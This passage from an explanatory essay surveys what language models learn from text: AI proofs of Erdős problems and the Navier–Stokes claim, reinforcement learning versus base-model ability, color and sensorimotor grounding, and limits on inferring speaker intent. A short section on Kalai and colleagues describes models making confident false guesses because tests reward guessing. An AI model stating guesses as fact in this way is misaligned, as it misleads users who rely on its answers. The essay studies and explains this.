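Other models trained on historical text include Ranke-4B and Machina Mirabilis. Levine and colleagues described talkie as the largest they knew of, and hoped to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in summer 2026. That model does not seem to have been released by the end of the summer. The project's website still described it as planned in mid-September, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper from the same month, lists the 13-billion-parameter version of talkie as one of the largest models of this kind.

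### Could a model have found general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues repeat the question but do not report trying to answer it.

By 1911, physicists had published special relativity and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. None of this entails general relativity, because an unseen planet or a slightly different law of gravity could also account for Mercury. General relativity gives the 43 arcseconds without any adjustable numbers, so the measurements made the theory more probable than many rivals. The text could also mislead, since a 1911 paper by Einstein predicted only half the bending of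 starlight that his finished theory gives.

The test would be hard to run fairly. One misdated 1919 article about Einstein could reveal the answer. An English corpus would also lack much of the relevant physics, which appeared in German.

The people who judged the answers would know the right theory, too. If a model proposed 1,000 theories and a physicist picked the one that resembles Einstein's, that choice would add at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information that did not come from the training text. This is a small part of the information needed to specify the theory, but it can be the difference between a discovery and a lucky guess. The model would have to select the theory itself, perhaps by calculating Mercury's orbit under each proposal.

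### Problems that nobody had solved

Testing a model on an unsolved math problem offers similar protection against contamination without requiring an old corpus, unless someone published a solution that has been forgotten. Mathematicians can also check a new proof without waiting for physical observations.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list of Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still unsolved in August 2026 because he considered them important and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

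OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
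| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts on the other problems all failed. Some of these failures may be due to Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture earlier in 2026, the ordinary proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a known result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

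The successes show that a machine can find proofs that no text contained. This does not conflict with the data-processing inequality, because the axioms of mathematics already entailed the theorems. Astra solved problem 74 every time, so luck is a poor explanation for that success. However, Astra had help beyond its training. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the models could run calculations, check drafts in Lean and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

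### What OpenAI has disclosed

The largest claims came from OpenAI. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents worked on it, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes the company describing the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

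Anyone can run the Lean check, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* (2026) points out. The check tests the proof's logic but cannot show where the ideas came from. Scientific American reports that the system used an approach called forcing, which the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. If he is right, people outside the company did part of the search by showing which method was promising.

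In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. The Next Web reported, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), that many came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the others. By October 29, Epoch AI counted 17 of Bloom's 68 problems as solved, many of them in this release. Mathematicians still have to check the manuscripts without Lean proofs one at a time.

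OpenAI has said less about how it gets such results. When it announced ten new theorems in the summer of 2026, it put the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People worked with the model to turn its arguments into papers. But Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. In an earlier exercise, OpenAI acknowledged that people had chosen some of its answers as the best of a few attempts.

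Outsiders cannot tell how reliable the system is without knowing how many times it failed. TechSpot describes a growing effort to train models on tasks with clear pass-or-fail checks, such as proofs and programs. OpenAI has not published the corpus or the full training procedure behind these results, so outsiders also cannot distinguish what the model learned from text and what it learned through rewards.

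Search alone is unlikely to explain the proofs. Choosing the one correct proof from 10,000 attempts adds at most 13.3 bits, while even a short proof takes thousands of bits to write down. So the model must have made good proofs far more probable than random text.

### Does reward teach anything new?

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model makes many attempts, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that current methods mostly make a model more reliable at what its base model could already do.

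Their evidence uses pass-at-k, the average share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. The table shows pass-at-k before and after reinforcement learning.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
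|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |

Training tripled the success rate on a single attempt but left the model unable to solve the second problem. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern on mathematics, programming and visual problems, where trained models solved more than base models with one attempt each but fewer with many. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

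With many attempts, though, a model is more likely to guess the right answer. In a contest where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read a sample of the solutions and found sound reasoning for most of the hard problems they checked. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and a language model judged the reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent contest problems, even with many attempts.

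Another reply is that researchers had stopped training too early. *ProRL* (2025) reports that a model trained for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The model improved most on tasks where the starting model was weakest. But the starting model had already trained on a stronger model's solutions, so the experiment does not compare reinforcement learning with what a model can learn from a corpus alone.

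The two sides also need to agree on what counts as having an ability. A base model gives nearly every string of text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would write any proof, as would a program that types at random. If a base model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, nobody will see it succeed, so training that raises the rate to one in two has, in practice, created an ability.

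Reward can build up to a hard problem through easier ones. This gets around a limit that seems to favor Yue and colleagues, which is that reward cannot strengthen a success that never occurs. Suppose a problem has three steps and the base model gets each right 1% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in a million attempts, too rarely for reward to help much. If training first rewards the steps separately until the model gets each right 90% of the time, it will solve the whole problem 73% of the time. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) found something like this in an artificial setting, where models rewarded for combining two invented text operations learned to combine more of them.

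A pass-or-fail reward adds at most one bit of information per attempt, but developers can run millions of attempts. Rewards could therefore have contributed a lot to the new theorems, even if the model first learned each step from text.

Outsiders cannot test this on the models behind the theorems, because OpenAI has not released their base models. The comparison could also cost $5.2 million if a base model made 256 attempts at each of Epoch AI's 68 problems, at up to $300 an attempt.

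## 2021 to August 2026: what text leaves undetermined

Every theorem that a model proves from the axioms of mathematics follows from those axioms. People write much less about how velvet feels, whom a speaker had in mind or when a stranger was born, and researchers have tried to measure how much a model can still learn about such things.

### Colors without sight

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared how people see colors with how three models trained only on text (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) represent color words. They used a dataset in which 51 people had named each of 330 color samples. This gave each color word an average position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distances match the differences people see. They then checked whether words for similar colors had similar vectors in the models.

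For the 18 most common color words, the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities reached 0.26 in BERT and 0.33 in RoBERTa, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was not significant when the researchers shuffled the colors. Simpler word vectors reached 0.23, and a table of PMI values, which are calculated from co-occurrence counts, reached 0.17, so those counts contain part of the pattern.

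In another test, a linear probe predicted the samples' positions in the color space. It explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation than it did with shuffled positions. But the researchers represented each sample by averaging the vectors of the words people had used for it. Similar samples get similar names, so the choice of names already carried some information about position, which makes the result less impressive. PMI values did almost as well, at about 70 points.

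The models matched human vision better for warm colors than for cool ones. They also did worse on color words that often occur in fixed combinations. (A phrase like "red tape" tells a reader nothing about red.)

A model can know which colors resemble each other without knowing which is which, just as a map built from similarities can come out rotated. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how much outside help a model needs to match words to colors or directions. They gave models a few examples that linked words to directions in a grid or to numerical color codes, then asked about other words. The largest model, a version of GPT-3, could often extend the pattern, for example from "left" to "right", while smaller models struggled. But many web pages list color names with their codes, so GPT-3 may have learned some of these links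 from its training text.

### Touch, taste and movement

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues had four models rate about 4,442 words on questions that people had already answered. The questions included how exciting a word is, how much people experience what it names by smelling it, and how much they experience it by moving their torso. The table shows the number of questions on which a model was not detectably worse than a second person at matching one person's ratings.

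| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on images | no | no | yes | yes |
| Emotion, size and other general questions (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on questions closely related to vision. A question's closeness to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. But GPT-4 probably differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of images.

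A model may also give poor ratings because it doesn't use relevant knowledge it has. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words. Before finetuning, the model's ratings of how visual things are had a slightly negative correlation with people's (−0.08), even though it can process images. On a separate set of words, finetuning raised the correlation between the model's pattern of similarities and people's from 0.19 to 0.72.

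Finetuning on Dutch ratings also raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's ratings of movement improved too. Finetuning helped much less when the researchers presented the information as questions and answers.

The model learned how people use the scale from the human ratings, but it could not have learned from them how much the hands matter for each new word. It must have drawn on what it had already learned about those words. The ratings that Xu and colleagues collected may therefore understate what their models had learned.

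*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found a similar difference between what models can judge and what they mention. The researchers asked 21 models to list what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, then sorted the answers into categories such as emotion and social life. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a favorite concert or a feeling of awe. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less. For each category, the researchers also compared how often models and people mentioned it for each noun. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97.

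The people in that study answered in German, which could explain part of the gap, but a second study with different words and categories gave a similar result (0.33, against 0.91 between people). Larger models did not reliably do better on either list. When the researchers instead asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as emotion and taste, larger models did better, and the best model reached 0.76, against an estimated limit of 0.89.

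All of this research on ratings used post-trained models, so the results don't show what a corpus alone teaches. A chatbot may also have learned to give dictionary-like answers when people ask about a word.

### What blind people know about appearance

People blind from birth learn about colors mostly from what others say. According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, they agree with sighted people more about the colors of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose color has a function, such as stop signs, than about the colors of other objects. A stop sign has to be noticeable, so people can explain its color. The color of a particular mug usually has no such explanation, and nobody may ever have mentioned it.

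*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. It also describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colors of fruit and vegetables but did not use color when sorting them into groups. As in the finding of Chlapanis and colleagues, the participants had information about color but did not use it unprompted.

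*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* also reports that blind people share much of sighted people's knowledge but differ in fine details, especially about animals. People rarely handle animals such as rhinos, though they can easily pick up objects such as bananas.

These studies make it plausible that language carries a lot of information about how things look. They cannot show how much, because blind people also use touch and hearing and read far less text than a language model does. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) describes language models as a useful tool for separating what language contributes from what the senses contribute.

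### Do text and images lead to the same representation?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same representation, because all the data comes from the same world. They tested this on about a thousand pictures with captions. For each caption, they found the ten other captions with the most similar representations in a language model. They did the same for each picture in a vision model, then counted how many of the ten matched.

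Better language models shared more neighbors with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16, far above the score of about 0.01 expected by chance. Complete agreement would score 1, so most of the models' neighbors still differed.

Later tests support a weaker version of the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated embeddings from one text model to another without any matched pairs. This is strong evidence of shared structure, but the models had all learned from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that similarity scores can rise merely because models are larger. After they corrected for this by comparing the scores with those for shuffled pairs, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Text and image models still partly matched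 in which items they placed near each other.

Models can also converge on a pattern that differs from the human one. In the word-listing experiments, models from different companies resembled one another more than they resembled people. Text and image models can agree only on what can be learned from both kinds of data. The caption "my new mug" does not give the mug's color, even if the two models match well on other things.

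### A ceiling on guessing what someone meant

The octopus argument concludes that something is missing from text but does not measure how much. In August 2026, Cheng and Cotterell proposed a measure for one kind of meaning, what a speaker intends on a particular occasion. Their theory has three variables. M is the intended meaning, U is the utterance, and C is the context, which includes everything else that the speaker and listener share. The uncertainty that remains after someone reads the utterance has two parts:

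H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who knows the context. I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that only the context resolves.

Suppose someone says "She's here" about one of two women, each equally likely. Someone who reads only those words has 1 bit of uncertainty about which woman is meant. If everyone in the room can see who has arrived, the context resolves the whole bit. If the room is too dark for anyone to tell, the bit is irreducible.

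To turn this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy, Cheng and Cotterell use a result called Fano's inequality. If there are n possible meanings and P is the probability of guessing the right one, then

P ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − h(P)] / log₂(n − 1)

where h(P) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The reasoning is that one can describe the intended meaning by first stating whether the guess was right, which takes h(P) bits on average, and then, if it was wrong, stating which of the other n − 1 meanings was correct. That takes at most log₂(n − 1) bits. The total has to cover the remaining uncertainty.

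Suppose there are ten possible meanings and the utterance leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The table shows how many bits this description could supply at different levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy | Whether the guess is right | Which meaning, if it is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 86.5% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 1.36 |

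An accuracy of 90% is impossible here because it would allow at most 0.79 bits of uncertainty. The highest possible accuracy with one bit of uncertainty is about 86.5%, which a reader can reach if one meaning has a probability of 86.5% and the other nine have 1.5% each. But if the bit comes from two equally likely meanings, as with the two women, nobody can do better than 50%.

The ceiling applies to anything computed from the utterance, including the internal activity of a language model that has trained on unlimited text.

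### Missing pronouns and color chips

Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the listener can tell who is meant. "Have chewing gum?" can mean "Do you have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 short television subtitles, 20.3% of which had a missing pronoun, and tried to identify which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant. Using a sample of 50,000 subtitles, they trained probes on the internal activity of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the models had been trained on images as well as text, but received only text in this test.

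A simple baseline copied the pronoun if the subtitle had one and otherwise guessed "I". It was right 85% of the time. The models did not do much better, and all stayed below the calculated ceiling, which the paper gives as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.

This is a weak test of the theory. The researchers distinguished only 13 forms when they calculated the ceiling, the 12 pronouns and a missing pronoun. For a reader who saw only the form, the baseline would already be about the best possible strategy, so a ceiling of 0.94 is loose. But the models read whole subtitles, and a good reader might beat a ceiling that ignores the other words. For example, "have chewing gum?" makes "you" more likely than "I". The models' failure to improve much on the baseline is more informative, although larger models might find clues that these missed.

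The color experiment used 38,975 successful rounds of a game. In each round, two people saw the same three colors, and one described a target color, such as "darkish red", so that the other could pick it out. A probe then predicted the target color from the model's representation of the description, without the other two colors. Color coordinates were scaled from 0 to 1, and a prediction counted as correct if it was less than 0.2 from the target. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was 70%, and every model stayed below it.

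Color is continuous, so Cheng and Cotterell chose a set of reference points, assigned each color to the nearest one and applied Fano's inequality to those points. Their proof assumes, wrongly in some cases, that any guess close enough to the true color leads to the right reference point. Suppose that shades lie on a line from 0 to 4, that guesses must be less than 1 away, and that the reference points are 0, 2 and 4. If the speaker always means 0.9 or 1.1, equally often, a listener who guesses 1 succeeds every time. But the two shades have different nearest points, so the formula puts the ceiling at about 77%. The figure of 70% for the color game is therefore an estimate, not a proven limit. The pronoun result avoids this problem because it uses Fano's inequality directly.

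### What counts as context

Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context. A language model often receives that conversation, because its training text contains whole novels and discussion threads, and its prompt can include everything said so far. If an earlier line reads "Lin, did you go to the shop?", the model has a good clue to the missing pronoun in "Have chewing gum?"

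If T is the part of the context that appears as text, the relevant uncertainty is H(M | U, T). On average this is never higher than H(M | U), and it can be much lower. The same inequality then gives a new upper limit for a reader who has both U and T. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of added context to future work, so their experiments do not show how much meaning a model still cannot recover when it reads the whole conversation.

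The ceiling also applies to people. A fluent Mandarin speaker who saw one subtitle without the scene would be just as uncertain about the missing pronoun, but would still know what every Mandarin pronoun means. Failing to recover what someone meant on one occasion is therefore different from failing to learn the language. The earlier theorem by Merrill and colleagues is more relevant to learning the language, because it concerns whether two expressions always have the same value.

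The paper's title, *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, suggests a broader conclusion than this. The theorem supports a narrower claim, that if the text available to the model is equally compatible with several intentions, no amount of training can recover which one was meant.

### Birthdays and other arbitrary facts

A model can infer a missing pronoun from the surrounding conversation, but it can rarely infer a stranger's birthday from other facts. If all 365 dates are equally likely, recording one takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Knowing the person's star sign would reduce that by about 3.6 bits. Without such a clue, knowing thousands of other people's birthdays doesn't help.

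Adam Kalai and colleagues used birthdays in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to explain why models make confident false statements. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 people's birthdays appear only once. About a fifth of any further mentions would then concern people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus, according to a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing. A base model asked about people drawn in the same way has to guess about a fifth of the time, and nearly all of those guesses will be wrong.

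The argument assumes the model gives a date. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, but a base model imitates text in which a date usually follows "was born on". Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often fails to correct this because most tests reward guessing. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that guesses gets about three right, while one that always answers "I don't know" gets none. If the test subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score about −995 and the other would still score zero.

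Their explanation does not cover every false statement. A model may get wrong a fact that the corpus states many times, as with the names that models could recall in only one direction. More or better training could fix that error, but it could not teach a model a birthday that nobody wrote down.

### What more computation can change

Finzi and colleagues argue that computation can create information. This is compatible with Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling, which holds for any amount of computation, because the two results concern different quantities. Finzi and colleagues' argument is about epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a reader with limited time can learn.

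Let W be a fact about the world and X the text. A reader with unlimited time still has an uncertainty of H(W | X) about the fact. A reader with limited time may have more, because some of what the text determines is hard to work out. More computation can remove this extra uncertainty, but it cannot lower H(W | X). This limit is another form of the data-processing inequality. The table applies this to a birthday.

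| What the text contains | Bits left for a reader with an hour | Bits left for a reader with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about the birthday | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| the person's star sign | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| the date, in a cipher that takes a year to break | 8.5 | 0 |

The reader with an hour cannot tell the cipher from random letters, although the text already contains all 8.5 bits of information about the date.

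Epiplexity, by contrast, need not concern any particular fact outside the text. AlphaZero, for instance, learned what it knew about positions from the rules of its games alone. Finzi and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, the randomly generated access keys in a configuration file, which contain many bits but almost nothing to learn.

This gives a partial test of why a model fails. If it succeeds after more computation on the same text, the text contained enough information. If it keeps failing, the text may not determine the answer, or the model or training method may be inadequate. Successes after finetuning on human ratings are harder to interpret because the ratings add information. In the pronoun experiment, the researchers could check whether the text lacked the necessary information by giving the models the preceding dialogue, and then the video.
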